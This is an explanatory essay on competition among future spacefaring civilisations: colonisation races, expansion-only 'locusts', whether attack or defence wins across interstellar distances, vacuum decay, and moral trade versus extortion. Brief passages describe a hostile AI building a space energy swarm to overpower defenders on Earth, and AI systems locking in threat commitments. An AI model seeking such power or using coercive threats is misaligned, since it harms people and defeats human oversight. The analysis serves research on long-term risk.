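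Hanson claimed only that his assumptions had at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years. The most doubtful assumption is that colonists must travel in a great many short hops, which would give selection the many generations it needs. Hanson supposed that no probe could quickly and reliably cross a million light years in one flight.

### Sandberg's long flights

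Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, assumed instead that advanced probes could fly directly to very distant targets, and reached a much more hopeful result. Such a race has few generations of probes, so selection has little time to work. As probes approach the speed of light, going faster also takes much more energy and soon brings almost no benefit.

A moving object's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass, c is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²), with v its speed. The table shows a probe's kinetic energy alongside the time it would need to travel a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

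| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Kinetic energy per kilogram, in units of c² | Travel time in millions of years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 1,111 |
| 0.99 | 6.09 | 1,010 |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 1,001 |

Going from 0.9 to 0.99 of light speed multiplies the energy needed by about 4.7 and shortens the trip by about 9%. Going on to 0.999 multiplies the energy by another factor of 3.5 and shortens the trip by less than 1%. Even that small saving could decide who arrives first, since a lead of one year is enough to claim an empty galaxy.

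Stopping also takes energy. A probe that brakes with a rocket has to carry the fuel, and even a perfect rocket, one that turned all its fuel into light, would need a launch mass 4.4 times the payload at 0.9 of light speed and 14 times at 0.99. With this fuel included, each kilogram delivered takes about fifteen times as much energy at the higher speed. Over the longest distances, however, the expansion of the universe slows probes down without any fuel.

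Gas and dust between the stars also limit a probe's speed. At 87% of light speed, the gas would deliver about 46 kilowatts per square metre to the probe's front, more than thirty times the intensity of sunlight at the Earth. At 94%, it would deliver about 150 kilowatts per square metre. Dust grains would hit with explosive force. Heavier shielding helps, but probes made of ordinary matter probably have a top speed that more energy cannot raise.

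With these limits, Sandberg found that powering even a very fast expansion would use a tiny part of the resources it could reach. If a civilisation could turn matter fully into energy, the mass of one solar system would be enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes, at about 96% of light speed, towards each of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe. Sandberg also considered a speed at which a probe's collisions with radiation left over from the Big Bang would start to create new particles. This would take about a hundred million times as much energy as reaching 87% of light speed. If one solar system could fuel the slower expansion, a hundred million could fuel the faster one, or about one in 10¹⁴ of the reachable stars.

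In the same model, if two groups start at the same time and can see each other's plans, the group with more resources wins everything. It sends the same probes to the same places and uses its extra energy to make each one slightly faster. The weaker group could concentrate on a few targets, but the stronger group could do the same, so the weaker group's best hopes are secrecy and surprise.

The weaker group could also benefit from a mistake by the stronger one. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. The weaker group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but if it first gathers fuel from nearby stars, it can arrive in 214 years. The stronger group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

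Rivals have less reason to rush when their goals are distant. Over a billion light years, a speed increase of one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for, so a group whose technology is still improving should often delay its launch. That would leave time to negotiate over distant galaxies, but much less over nearby stars, where a year's delay is harder to make up.

### Whether later stages burn more

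Sandberg found that rivals could still use up a lot of resources once they reached the top speed. Neither could go faster, so each could only launch more probes and hope that one happened to arrive first. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets. A side's chance of winning is roughly its share of the probes, so the race becomes Tullock's contest again.

How much the race destroys depends on whether the competitors use captured resources to compete for more. Suppose that two sides each own half of a galaxy and compete for another, equally rich galaxy. If each burns a quarter of a galaxy on probes, together they lose half a galaxy, or a quarter of the total. If they kept using each galaxy to compete for the next, they would eventually burn half of everything. If they instead launched all their probes from the solar system at the start, they could burn at most the solar system's resources.

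A few stops on a long flight seem worthwhile. Sandberg reports that a probe launched once at half the speed of light could travel about 4 billion light years before the expansion of the universe carried its targets out of reach. Speeding up again every billion years would extend this to about 7.5 billion. Only one probe, or enough to replace expected losses, has to speed up at each stop, so the stops need not use much fuel if nobody else is racing for the same galaxies.

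Sandberg's figures suggest that a universal wildfire is unlikely, but they assume that probes can survive for hundreds of millions of years, which nobody can test. Hanson's model seems more plausible within a galaxy, where stars are close together and colonists might stop thousands of times. Even there, selection would have little time to work if one party could send probes directly to every star. Sandberg still warns against treating settlement as harmless, because nobody can enforce rules on all the colonists once they are far apart. Energy might also be far more useful if saved for the very distant future, when computers could do more with it in a colder universe.

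### Locusts

Most parties in these races want to use the resources they capture. One might want to build happy societies and another to make as many paperclips as possible, but both lose something they care about when they burn a galaxy to arrive slightly sooner. Some writers on the far future contrast them with "locusts", agents that value only expansion and so want each galaxy only as fuel for reaching the next.

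Rivals who want to use resources can gain by agreeing to slow down. In Tullock's contest for a prize of 100, two equal rivals can expect 25 each if they race and 50 each if they share. This holds even if their values differ, since the paperclip maker would also rather have 50 than 25. They still need a way to enforce the agreement.

A locust does not regard burned fuel as waste, so an offer to save some is worthless to it. It might accept a border that gave it more territory than it expected to win by racing, but it would then burn everything on its side as fast as it could. A rival that slowed down to show goodwill would lose territory. If locusts could also attack settled systems, their neighbours would have to keep devoting resources to defence. A treaty to limit weapons would not appeal to the locusts, because they would see no other use for their resources.

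Locusts might have less of an advantage than this suggests, because others can imitate them. A party that wanted happy societies could expand at full speed and begin to build only once there were no more galaxies to claim. Its probes would have to carry instructions about what to do later, but these would add very little to the knowledge a probe needs anyway. If the extra load slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, the locust's probe would arrive less than nine hours earlier after a flight of a billion years. That lead could not keep growing forever, because the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. Probes could also compare many copies of their instructions to correct errors, which would make them much less likely than living things to drift towards valuing expansion for its own sake.

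If burning a galaxy gives a real advantage, a party that imitated the locusts by burning as much would keep its place but have little left to build with, and a party that burned less would fall behind. Locusts would then be an exception to what Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that any strategy for gaining long-run influence is open to others with similar resources, whatever their values. If Sandberg's figures are right, the extra fuel would gain the locusts little, so imitation should mostly work. If Hanson's are right, anyone who stayed at the front would have to behave almost exactly like a locust.

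Nobody is known to want only expansion. Locusts could appear by selection, as in Hanson's model, or because someone built an AI with a badly chosen goal. It is also uncertain how bad a universe full of them would be. They would need great intelligence to build starships and outwit competitors, and some people think minds that intelligent would probably be conscious and might enjoy some things. Others expect competition to eliminate every trait that does not help them expand, including any happiness.

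Since agreements would not restrain locusts, other parties would have to stop anyone from creating them or reach the available resources first. Hanson's later account suggests that prevention could work while the region around Earth is still growing or inventing quickly, because it can then send richer and more advanced forces after any colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows and the fastest colonists are far enough away, nobody can catch them. To get to the resources first, the other parties would need to hold more resources than the locusts and notice the launch in time. If a locust probe left at 99% of the speed of light and the others noticed a century later, even a radio signal would need another 9,900 years to catch up with it.

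## Whether attack or defence wins across interstellar distances

Once every reachable galaxy has an owner, the owners might still fight over them. Whether an attack would be worthwhile depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how many resources an attacker must use, relative to a defender, to take or destroy what the defender holds. If an attacker must use 1,000 times as much as the defender, a defender that puts a thousandth of its resources into defence forces the attacker to use up as much as it could gain. The first division of space should then last, and war should waste very little. If the attacker must use only twice as much, the defender has to put half of its resources into defence for the same protection. If attacking takes fewer resources than defending, no amount of defence makes conquest unprofitable, and everyone has a reason to strike first.

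In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagined a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, a large galaxy 2.5 million light years away. In his scenario, each galaxy has a single owner that controls all its energy and has nothing useful left to invent. He concluded that an attacker would need far more resources than a well-prepared defender, though he warned that he is not a physicist.

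### Lasers

Lasers around many stars could all fire at one target in the other galaxy. Almost nothing lies between the galaxies to absorb the light, and the defender gets no warning because nothing travels faster than the beam. Millidge supposes a combined power of about 10³⁵ watts and calculates that it could blow the Earth apart in 10 microseconds, but by his own estimate this takes 10³² joules, which 10³⁵ watts would need about a millisecond to deliver. Doing it in 10 microseconds would take 10³⁷ watts, roughly all the starlight of the Milky Way. The error barely affects the conclusion, since the sun's output alone, focused on the Earth, would supply the required energy in three days.

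A beam also spreads as it travels. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of the essay, objects that Millidge's lasers, thousands of kilometres across, are far too small. This is correct. A laser makes a spot of radius 1.22λL/D, where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the laser array. To keep the spot to a radius of 300 kilometres in the other galaxy using visible light, the array would have to be about 50 million kilometres wide, a third of the distance from the Earth to the sun. But the critique's own figure for the width, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, is at least 2,000 times too large.

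The error matters little for anything near a star. Lasers only 100 kilometres wide could light up a circle the size of the Earth's orbit, and 10³⁵ watts spread over that circle would be a billion times as intense as sunlight on the Earth. Operators of lasers scattered across a galaxy could also coordinate an attack by agreeing on a target and a time long in advance. The critique argues that they could not, because signals take thousands of years to pass between the lasers.

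The defender's best response is to keep moving. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the information used to aim the beam is five million years old by then. Astronomers could predict a star's position that far ahead, but not that of a habitat that drifts between the stars and sometimes changes course. If the habitat could have changed its speed by 30 metres per second, about the speed of a car on a motorway, it might be anywhere in a circle half a light year in radius. A beam of 10³⁵ watts spread over that circle would be no stronger than ordinary sunlight. If the attacker used all 10³⁷ watts, a speed change of 300 metres per second would force it to spread the beam widely enough to reduce it to the same strength.

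Millidge advises defenders to draw the gas out of their stars and share it among billions of wandering habitats, which could run on fusion for billions of years. Against these habitats, an attacker would use a galaxy's starlight to warm one patch of space, while each habitat would use a little fuel. His other suggestion, hiding behind a black hole, looks worse because the black hole's gravity would bend passing light inwards and gather some of the beam behind it, an objection raised in the critique.

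### Relativistic projectiles

A projectile moving at 90% of the speed of light needs no explosives, because each kilogram carries as much kinetic energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT, more than half the yield of the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested. Unlike a beam, it can search for its target as it approaches and steer towards it, so it threatens the wandering habitats that lasers would miss.

A projectile is also slower than light, which gives the defender time. At 90% of light speed, it takes about 2.78 million years to cross 2.5 million light years. Light from its launch takes 2.5 million years, so a defender who saw the launch would have about 280,000 years' warning. Millidge gives a figure of 250,000 years. At 99% of light speed, the warning falls to about 25,000 years, but the attacker needs nearly five times as much energy per kilogram. The attacker could also hide its launches among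 the normal activity of a busy galaxy and keep the projectiles cold and dark, so that the defender noticed them much later.

A defender can deflect a projectile instead of destroying it, because one that is slightly off course will almost certainly fly on into empty space. A laser can do this by boiling material off one side, so that the escaping gas pushes the projectile sideways. But *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* argues that this would require a lot of energy, and estimates that shifting a million-tonne projectile by 100 kilometres, starting when it is a light hour away, would take about 10²⁰ joules.

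That estimate allows 4,000 seconds for the push to work. But the defender would not see the projectile for the first 3,600 seconds, and its laser beam would then need time to reach the projectile. That would leave only about 210 seconds for the push, which would have to be 19 times as strong. Even then, the defender would use less than a fifty-thousandth of the 10²⁶ joules that the projectile carries, so Millidge's account needs correcting but still holds.

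The number of projectiles is a bigger problem for the defender than their energy. Near its target, the same projectile could split into a billion pellets of one kilogram each. Millidge thinks a defensive laser system built around a star might deflect up to thousands of projectiles per second. At a thousand per second, one system would deflect about 210,000 pellets in 210 seconds, so a defender with only that much warning would need nearly 5,000 systems to protect one target. Defenders therefore need to detect projectiles early, and could do so by posting sensors far outside their galaxy and scattering dust along the likely approaches. A grain weighing a millionth of a gram would hit a pellet with the energy of about 28 kilograms of TNT, which would damage the pellet and reveal its position.

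### Invasion fleets

An attacker who wants to use the other galaxy, not just wreck it, eventually has to send something that can stop there. A ship that brakes with a rocket has to carry a lot of fuel, as a colonist's probe does. According to the critique, a ship could brake without fuel by using a magnetic field as a sail to drag against the thin gas between galaxies, but the sail would glow. Millidge expects a large fleet to spend thousands of years slowing down in full view of defenders who have all their industry nearby, while the invaders' reinforcements would be millions of years away.

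He therefore expects an attacker to begin with lasers and projectiles, timed to land together, and keep firing for millions of years. The attacker could not see the effects of its first laser strike until five million years after firing. It would wait until the defender's sensors had gaps before sending small probes to build copies of themselves from the wreckage. Once established, the probes could build their own lasers and fire at targets hundreds or thousands of light years away instead of millions.

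Such probes come closest to making attack possible with few resources. Only one has to survive, while the defender has to watch an entire galaxy and destroy every new colony before it grows. Millidge thinks a defender could easily do this in peacetime but would find it harder under bombardment. He still expects most attackers to use more resources than they could gain. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would end up with fewer by invading its neighbours than by staying at home. The exceptions would be an attacker that hated its neighbour, or one that caught a young civilisation before it had prepared.

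### Nearby, weak or immobile defenders

Much of the defender's advantage comes from distance, as the table shows. The attacker's information about the target is as old as the time light takes to travel there and back. The last column assumes the defender sees the launch.

| Distance between the sides | Age of the attacker's information when its laser hits | How far a change of 1 metre per second moves the target in that time | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed |
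|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 280,000 years |
| 10 light years | 20 years | 630,000 km | 13 months |
| 1 light hour | 2 hours | 7 km | 7 minutes |

Between neighbouring stars, defenders could still dodge, but with more effort. A habitat ten light years away would need to change its speed by about 470 metres per second every few years to dilute a beam carrying the whole output of a sun-like star to the strength of sunlight. Inside one planetary system, large structures could hardly dodge at all. Millidge accepts that attack and defence are much more evenly matched at these shorter ranges, though he still gives defence a small advantage.

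He also assumes that the two sides are equally strong, which the critique calls circular. If one side owned a galaxy and the other a single star, the larger side could spend 1,000 or even a million times as much as the smaller. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, the larger side would lose resources by attacking, which should deter it if it only wanted more resources. It might still attack if it feared or hated the smaller side.

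Staying safe could also require sacrifices in peacetime. The most efficient way to use a star may be to surround it with solar collectors, but these would be easy targets because they cannot leave the star. Dense clusters of computers think faster than scattered ones, because signals have less far to travel, but they are also easier to hit. If giving up these advantages meant that everyone could do a fifth less with their resources, a fifth of the value would be lost on a linear view, even without a war. Scattering would not hide anyone either. The critique points out that dispersed habitats give off as much waste heat in total as concentrated ones, and an approaching projectile could home in on it.

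A commenter on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, raised the problem of easy targets but still put the chance that defence has the advantage in most respects at about 80%. The commenter therefore thought leaving "locusts", which want only to expand, completely unchecked might lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith was warier, saying that he often meets people who are confident that defence wins in space and that their confidence amazes him, though he is no expert on the physics.

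The calculations above make 80% look reasonable for well-prepared rivals in separate galaxies, because some of the defender's margins are large enough to absorb a thousandfold error. They support much less confidence about rivals who share a galaxy, and hardly any about rivals who share a solar system. They all assume that nobody discovers new physics that favours attack. Millidge, for example, excludes wormholes and faster-than-light travel, either of which would remove the delays the defender relies on.

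### Destroying what nobody can take

A party that nobody could conquer might still be destroyed by vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, much as a ball can rest in a hollow partway down a hill. If something knocked one small region into a lower-energy state, the change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light and alter the effective laws of physics wherever it went. Moving habitats and laser defences would be useless against it, and no one could see it coming in time to respond. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely it is that vacuum decay is possible and that advanced technology could start it.

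*Destroying the universe*, an essay on whether anyone could do this deliberately, puts the chance that space is in such an unstable state at about 90%. But it gives only about a 25% chance that a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy could trigger the decay, combining a 10% chance of doing it through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, with a 16% chance of doing it through effects of quantum gravity. It considers success very unlikely with only the resources of the Earth or the solar system. The commenter who favoured defence guessed about a 40% chance that some agents could do it. These are personal judgements about physics that nobody can yet test, but the probabilities are far too high to ignore when everything within reach is at stake.

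The commenter did not count vacuum decay against the claim that defence wins, because it would give an attacker no territory. But on a linear view, losing the galaxies to vacuum decay would be worse than losing them to a conqueror, who would at least use them for something. The commenter also mentioned other chain reactions that might be possible, such as making stars explode or collapsing large bodies into black holes. These would do less damage because they would not spread through empty space.

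Jordan Stone, the survey's first author, argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that if hundreds of thousands of independent groups settle the galaxy, one of them will almost inevitably cause a catastrophe of this kind unless something very effective governs them all. Suppose there are 100,000 groups, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing one. There is then about a 63% chance that at least one such catastrophe happens within 10,000 years, and it is almost certain within 100,000 years.

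That reasoning works only if such a catastrophe is possible. If *Destroying the universe* is right about vacuum decay, there is a three-in-four chance that nobody could start it, however many groups there were. The remaining one-in-four chance is still a strong reason to set rules for settlers before they leave.

### Attack and defence in orbit

Around the Earth, attacker and defender are a few hundred to a few thousand kilometres apart, and military writers disagree about which has the advantage. Satellites follow predictable paths, carry little fuel and often stop being useful if they leave their orbits. An attacker can choose when to strike and can use newer technology than a satellite designed ten or twenty years ago.

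In *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024), Goodman, a Space Force major, argues that these conditions favour attack and make conflict more likely. In 2008 the United States spent $40 to $60 million to shoot down one of its own satellites, which had cost hundreds of millions. Goodman puts the cost of attack at no more than a quarter of the target's cost. He also gives the example of GPS, which needs 24 satellites that would cost about $11.9 billion. Experimenters used a $420 radio to stop a nearby drone from using GPS.

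Neither comparison measures the offence-defence balance very well. The satellite had already failed, so it could not have defended itself. A jammer affects only the area around it and leaves the satellites unharmed. More importantly, Goodman compares the cost of an attack with the price of its target, when the relevant cost is that of protecting or replacing the service the target provides.

In *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, Townsend (2020) agrees that attack has a strong advantage against a single satellite. Against a group of satellites that can do one another's work, he finds the balance roughly neutral, depending on how many there are and how easily their owner can replace them. Defence has a slight advantage if the attacker wants to stop a whole country from using space, because the country can switch to other satellites, including commercial ones. Some satellites,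 especially those that watch for nuclear missiles, have no such substitutes, and an attack on them could look like the start of a nuclear war.

Since Townsend wrote, the number of working satellites has risen about sevenfold. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance decisively towards defence. If a mass-produced satellite cost $2 million to build and launch, a $50 million missile would cost 25 times as much as its target, reversing Goodman's ratio. But jamming remains cheap. In *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, a discussion at the Washington think tank CSIS, a speaker said that nearly every country surveyed had some form of electronic warfare, while far fewer had more escalatory weapons.

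Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that attack has an inherent advantage in space. On land, defenders can hide, fortify their positions and stay close to their supplies, but satellites can do none of these things. The best defence in space would therefore be an immediate counterattack. Kleitz accepts that this gives both sides more reason to strike first, but thinks deterrence and arms control could still prevent war.

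Beliefs about the balance can be dangerous even if they are wrong. Townsend warns that countries which believe attack has the advantage will build weapons instead of looking for ways to reassure one another. Defensive measures can also alarm a rival. Goodman points out that a country that can launch replacement satellites within days could launch weapons just as quickly.

### Before anyone has dispersed

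Everyone alive today is on or near one planet, whose path astronomers can predict far into the future. In a 2026 video about Millidge's essay, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours notes that humanity has none of the protections the essay describes. He isn't much worried about an alien attack in the next thousand years, since there has been none in the past billion years. Rivals on Earth are a more obvious danger, because they would all be within range of one another's weapons when they began to build in space.

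If defence later becomes easy, this early period matters even more. Wiblin expects whoever settles a galaxy first to keep it, so a land grab lasting a few million years would decide who owns what for the rest of time. Legal claims would add little to that ownership. A lasting division would prevent most waste from war, but it would also protect bad owners. Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed out that if some distant region became full of suffering, nobody outside could fight a just war to end it.

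If galaxies are easy to defend, peace among their eventual owners could be very stable. But the first division of galaxies would then last, which could make war in the solar system more tempting now, especially for parties with linear values, who consider twice the resources twice as good.

*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a scenario in which governments might keep their defensive AI systems on Earth because their voters or laws did not support settling space. A hostile AI could then gather far more energy in space than its opponents had on Earth. A swarm of collectors that caught a millionth of the sun's output could aim more than 2,000 times as much power at the Earth as the planet receives in sunlight.

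A commenter on the same essay replied that a huge laser in space would be fragile, and that defenders on Earth could wreck it with a projectile for much less than it cost to build. This objection is convincing for the early stages of construction, when most industry would still be on Earth. But a swarm that began with as much power as all the sunlight falling on Earth would need only eleven doublings to reach a millionth of the sun's output. At some point during that growth, the swarm would gain the advantage over Earth, and a government that waited to be sure of the swarm's purpose might act too late.

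## Compromise and threats between parties with different values

Even if nobody could invade a well-defended galaxy, its owner would still have reasons to bargain with its neighbours. Parties who want different things can often trade so that each gets most of what it wants. But a party could also use its own territory to do something the others hated, and demand concessions to stop.

### Fighting for everything or settling

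In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), the essayist Brian Tomasik imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

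The welfarists could instead offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots or simulations that feel no pain. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as victory, so each side would get 60 for certain. Both would gain even if the race wasted no resources, because each gives up what matters least to it, whereas rivals who want the same thing gain from a settlement mainly by avoiding the damage of a fight.

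Each side's power determines the terms of a compromise, as it does when countries bargain to avoid a war. Tomasik wants to reduce wild-animal suffering, but he would not settle early for small concessions because he thinks the movement to reduce it could grow a lot. He compares this to start-up founders deciding whether to sell. Founders can end up worse off by refusing an offer, as Groupon's did. It turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value had fallen below that.

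People with opposing values often miss bargains that would benefit both sides. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2008 that charities for and against gun control could each cut their campaigning by the same amount and send the money saved to a cause both supported, such as aid to poor countries. The idea hasn't caught on, perhaps because each side overrates its own campaigning. Offering money can even make a deal harder to reach if one side holds a value sacred, though people will sometimes give up one sacred value in return for another.

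A few parties might prefer gambling on getting all the resources to splitting them. If someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, ten units of matter are worth 100 to them and five are worth only 25. An even chance of getting all ten is worth 50, twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik expects such values to be rare.

### When the gains are large

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a more extreme example. In it, most people would be content with a much better version of ordinary life, while a smaller group of total utilitarians would want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other reachable galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

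Suppose the majority places 99% of its value on the Milky Way and 1% on the other 20 billion or so galaxies, while the utilitarians value every galaxy equally. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take the rest, the majority gets 99 out of 100 by its own values, and the utilitarians get more than 99.99 by theirs. The utilitarians could do well even if they were very weak. If they had only a 1% chance of winning a fight, the expected value of fighting would be 1 for them and 99 for the majority. Both sides would do better with a deal that gave the majority the Milky Way and a tenth of the other galaxies, which would be worth 99.1 to the majority and about 90 to the utilitarians.

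Differences in patience can be just as useful. A group that gives each year 1% less weight than the year before would lose less than 1% of what it cared about by giving up everything after the first 500 years. A patient group could help the impatient one now in exchange for the billions of years after that. Groups could also trade if they have different attitudes to risk. For example, nobody may know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious group could take the galaxies it was sure of and leave a larger number of doubtful ones to a group that didn't mind the risk.

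The parties can sometimes share resources instead of dividing them. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, if one group cared only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members had both. If making blissful people wise as well used a tenth of the resources, each group would get 90% of what it would get from controlling all the resources, compared with 50% from an even split.

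Some people want so little that others could satisfy them while giving up almost nothing. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described someone who needs only their own corner of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing repugnant. That person could be confident of a great future even if people with other values controlled nearly everything, provided those people would give up little by avoiding repugnant things.

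### When the gains are small

Trade helps much less if both parties have linear values and want the same matter for different purposes. A galaxy full of one group's ideal minds may be almost worthless to a group with a different ideal. If no mixture serves both, two equal groups get 50 each however they divide the galaxies. They can still avoid the losses of a fight, but they can't gain anything more by trading.

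Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who think worship matters most but who each worship a different god. Neither has much to offer the other, since nobody can worship both gods at once. Either would find it easier to trade with someone who cared mostly about the environment.

Great wealth might make this problem common. People satisfy their ordinary wants first, and their remaining wants may have no natural limit. Some might spend their galaxies on helping others, while others might collect galaxies or fill them with shrines to themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear values as in the whole population. If altruists made up one in a thousand people, and everyone with modest wants sold their claims to distant space, altruists might end up with about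 1% of it.

People who still have ordinary wants might give up distant galaxies in return for a good life on Earth, but would ask for much more once they were rich enough to take that life for granted. This is a reason to bargain early, although doing so would hurt groups that expect to grow, such as Tomasik's.

Distance also makes compromise harder. Tomasik calculates that a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years across, would need about 110 million years to gather its members and send them home. The owners of a distant galaxy could also destroy any inspector sent there. It would therefore be easiest to agree before anyone leaves. The parties could assign each faction its own region, or they could send the same mixed settlement everywhere, which would stop any faction from settling more than its share. Either plan would work only if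 the settlers kept roughly the same values for billions of years. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that superintelligent AI will make contracts unbreakable, which would remove much of the need for inspectors.

### Telling extortion from trade

Extortion can also end in an agreement, but the target would prefer that the threatener had never existed. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Suppose Bob starts with 100 units of resources, Alice demands 30, and the cruelty would be as bad for him as losing 50. If he gives in, he has 70 left. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he is as badly off as if he had 50. Without Alice, he would have kept all 100. An ordinary trade would leave him at least as well off as he would have been without her.

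The test needs some care because a bird lover might wish that the seller of a caged bird had never existed, yet Moorhouse and MacAskill include paying to set the bird free among their examples of honest moral trade. Whether the trade is honest depends on why the seller caged the bird. A shopkeeper who sells pets gives up a normal sale, but some traders in Asia trap wild birds because worshippers will pay to release them. So a better baseline is what the other party would have done if the target had nothing to offer.

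Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob loves, or to withhold something good. In the notes to *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill say such threats worry them less than threats to cause harm, because causing harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources.

The defences that would keep peace between galaxies would not protect against this threat, because Alice could carry it out at home, on beings she had created for the purpose, and Bob could not reach them.

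### How a few executed threats could cancel most value

Threateners want their targets to give in, so a threat that works does no direct harm. But threateners will sometimes misjudge their targets, and may carry out the threat because they have committed to doing so or want their future threats to be believed. Carrying out a threat wastes resources on something the threatener doesn't want and makes the target suffer.

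The damage depends on how heavily harms weigh against goods. Suppose the best possible use of all resources is worth 100, and people spend 1% of resources on harms that weigh 100 times as much as equal goods. The remaining 99% produces 99 units of good, the harms subtract 100, and the total is −1. In general, if a share f of resources goes to harms with weight w, the total is 100(1 − f) − 100wf, which reaches zero when f is 1/(1 + w).

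| Weight of harms relative to equal goods | Total if 1% of resources goes to harms | Share of resources that brings the total to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 50% |
| 10 | 89 | 9.1% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.99% |

A classical utilitarian, who gives equal weight to equal amounts of pleasure and pain, would therefore lose only two points out of 100. People who think that almost no amount of happiness can make up for torture would use a weight much higher than 1. A classical utilitarian might also use a weight that high after discovering that extreme suffering takes far fewer resources to produce than equally extreme happiness.

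Nobody knows whether 1% is a realistic figure for the share of all resources used to carry out threats. The share would be 1% if the parties committed 5% of all resources to threats and had to carry out one in five. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked deeply into threats. Little public research on the subject exists, partly because people fear that spreading it would make threats more likely.

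A future is mostly great if it achieves most of the value it could have had. Whether a moral view would still count the future as mostly great depends on whether, under that view, there is a limit to how good things can get and whether enough good can make up for bad.

| How the view counts value | Chance of a mostly great future if a small share of resources goes to executed threats |
|---|---|
| Limited good; good can offset bad; bad not much heavier | Likely |
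| Limited good; good can offset bad; bad much heavier | Unlikely |
| Limited good; good and bad counted separately | Unlikely, and the total is probably zero or negative |
| Unlimited good; bad not much heavier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless others' aims are unusually compatible |
| Unlimited good; bad much heavier | Unlikely |

The views with a limit differ so much because so many galaxies are reachable. Suppose the limit on good is one galaxy's worth, and 1% of the 20 billion reachable galaxies go to threats that are carried out. If good offsets bad before the limit applies, and the two weigh the same, 19.8 billion good galaxies more than make up for 200 million bad ones, and the future is as good as possible. If good and bad are counted separately, the good adds only one galaxy's worth, while the bad subtracts one galaxy's worth if it has the same limit and 200 million if it has none.

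If nobody carried out threats, only the views that set no limit on how much good is possible would still fall short, because their holders have less to gain from trade. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will achieve about 5 to 10% of its possible value on average. He considers moral trade the most likely route to a near-best future. But part of his case for optimism leaves aside the risk of vast suffering, which he calls a "big caveat".

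Successful threats can do damage too. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with the right values may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are willing to.

### Refusing every threat

If everyone knew that a target would never give in, threatening it would be pointless. Suppose a threatener gains 10 from a successful threat and loses 1 by carrying out a failed one. Threatening is then worthwhile if the target gives in more than about 9.1% of the time. A threatener who knew that the target gave in 9% of the time would leave it alone. If the target gave in 10% of the time, the threatener would make threats and carry out nine out of ten of them. A target that almost always refuses could therefore do worse than one that always refuses, or even one that usually gives in.

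People already have some protection against coercion. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) note in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* that feelings about fairness and revenge seem to commit many people to resisting bad treatment, and that a reputation for resisting coercion can be valuable. An AI might be able to commit itself more firmly and prove that it has.

However, a threatener could also make commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If neither can check on the other quickly enough, both may commit before discovering that their demands add up to 120%. Each could promise to back down if the other had already committed, but might fear that the other would exploit the promise. Each might also see itself as the victim refusing an unfair demand, so a rule against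 giving in to threats would not settle the dispute unless they agreed on what was fair.

Refusal also fails to stop someone who would do the harm anyway, out of hatred or to intimidate future targets. And a target that cared intensely about preventing suffering might find it hard to keep refusing once the suffering had begun.

### Laws against threats

Most legal systems punish blackmail and threats of violence, and many let people out of contracts they signed under duress. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that these laws still leave room for threats that destroy a great deal of value, which suggests that it is hard to distinguish threats from trades objectively. It would be especially hard if people could rewrite their own desires. A group might make itself really enjoy something its neighbours hated, then offer to give it up for a price. Everything after the change would look like an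 ordinary trade, so a court could recognise the extortion only by establishing why the group had changed.

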